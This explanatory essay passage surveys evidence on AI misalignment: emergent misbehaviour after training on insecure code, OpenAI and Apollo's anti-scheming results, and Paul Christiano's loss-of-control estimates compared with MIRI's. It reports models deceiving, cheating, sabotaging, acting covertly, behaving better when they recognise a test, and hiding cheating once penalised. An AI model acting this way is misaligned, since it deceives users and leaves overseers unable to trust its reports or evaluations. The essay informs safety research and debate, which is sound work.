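In 2025, Owain Evans and his colleagues found that a language model trained on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen* reports that the model praised dictators and gave harmful advice. The wider misbehaviour did not appear when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class.

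A pessimist can say that a small change in training ruined the model's character in a way few people predicted. An optimist can answer that the model seems to have a general notion of good and bad conduct, and that training might also push it toward good conduct. The result with the class slightly supports the optimist, because the model responded to the code's apparent purpose as well as the code itself.

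In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported an attempt to train models not to act covertly. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The researchers found that part of the improvement came from the trained model recognising more often that it was in a test, so the result is a smaller success for trial and error than it first appears.

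Evidence has counted most against the premise that serious failures appear only in dangerous systems. Researchers have seen deception, cheating and sabotage in models incapable of taking over, as Christiano and Shah expected. Yudkowsky can still argue that these are the early problems, and that no experiment has reproduced the situation of an AI with a clear chance to kill its makers. He also predicted that problems might return after a first patch, and models that hide their cheating when developers penalise it fit that prediction quite well.

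Good behaviour in current models is similarly hard to interpret. In a March 2026 interview with Shapira, *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that later AI will probably be ruthless even though today's models seem friendly. He expects the most dangerous systems to work more like brains than like language models. If he is right, neither friendliness nor cheating in language models is good evidence of how those systems will behave.

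### Christiano's warning and where others stand

When he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, Christiano wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* reports that Christiano did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. He thought that fully automated AI research could advance algorithms more within six months than researchers had in the nearly ten years since they developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people* adds that he thought such automation might arrive in anywhere from several months to several years.

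His published estimates have changed less than the headlines suggest. He gave the first estimate below to AI Impacts in 2019. Fortune's *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023) reports the second, and Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports the two from September 2026. He gave the others in interviews and lectures that November.

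| Date | What he was estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Loss in the future's expected value from failing to align AI | about 10% |
| 2023 | AI takeover in which many or most people die | 10–20% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | 4% |
| September 2026 | The same within three years | 15% |
| November 2026 | Loss of control within one year | nearer 10% than 1% |
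| November 2026 | AI takeover if developers build AI as fast as possible | about 50% |

The rows measure different things, so they don't form a trend. In 2023 Christiano also told the podcast Bankless that the chance of doom might rise to 50-50 shortly after AI reached human level, which is close to the figure in the last row. His estimate of when superintelligence will arrive has changed most. In November 2026 he said there was about a one in three chance it would arrive within a year if developers did not slow down. Zvi remarks that, timing aside, Christiano could have described nearly the same world in 2016.

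Only some of the evidence behind the later dates is public. Christiano cites a benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours, on which the share of AI systems' work that was acceptable rose from under 2 per cent to around 40 per cent in a year. Infobae reports that three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic reviewing private data and reached a similar conclusion about the pace of progress, but could not publish what they saw. Christiano says that any figure for the risk expresses a subjective opinion.

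Other estimates vary widely. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and that Geoffrey Hinton does not find 10 per cent unreasonable. Gary Marcus still sees no credible way for humanity to disappear soon. Herd's post cites Shah and Christiano as people who know the arguments well and give much lower estimates than MIRI's leaders. Herd also thinks people underestimate how much of MIRI's pessimism is about human institutions. MIRI's leaders have sometimes suggested that alignment might be fairly easy but that people would still have a good chance of getting it wrong.

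On that point, Christiano has moved somewhat closer to MIRI. He worries that companies can't stop spies from stealing their models, and that their oversight is too immature for them to notice when things start to go wrong. But he still explains the technical danger differently. He expects it to come from models that learn in training to chase high scores, and he regards current remedies as promising but partial. He doesn't claim that practice on weaker systems is nearly useless, or that a first attempt is almost bound to fail.

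Christiano wants developers to slow down until security and oversight are good enough, while MIRI wants governments to stop work on superintelligence altogether. Christiano expects realistic precautions to bring the risk well below 50%, though not to an acceptable level. A few years of slower development would help test the two views. Christiano's case for learning by trial and error becomes stronger if remedies that work on one generation of models keep working on the next, and MIRI's case becomes stronger if they fail with each new generation.
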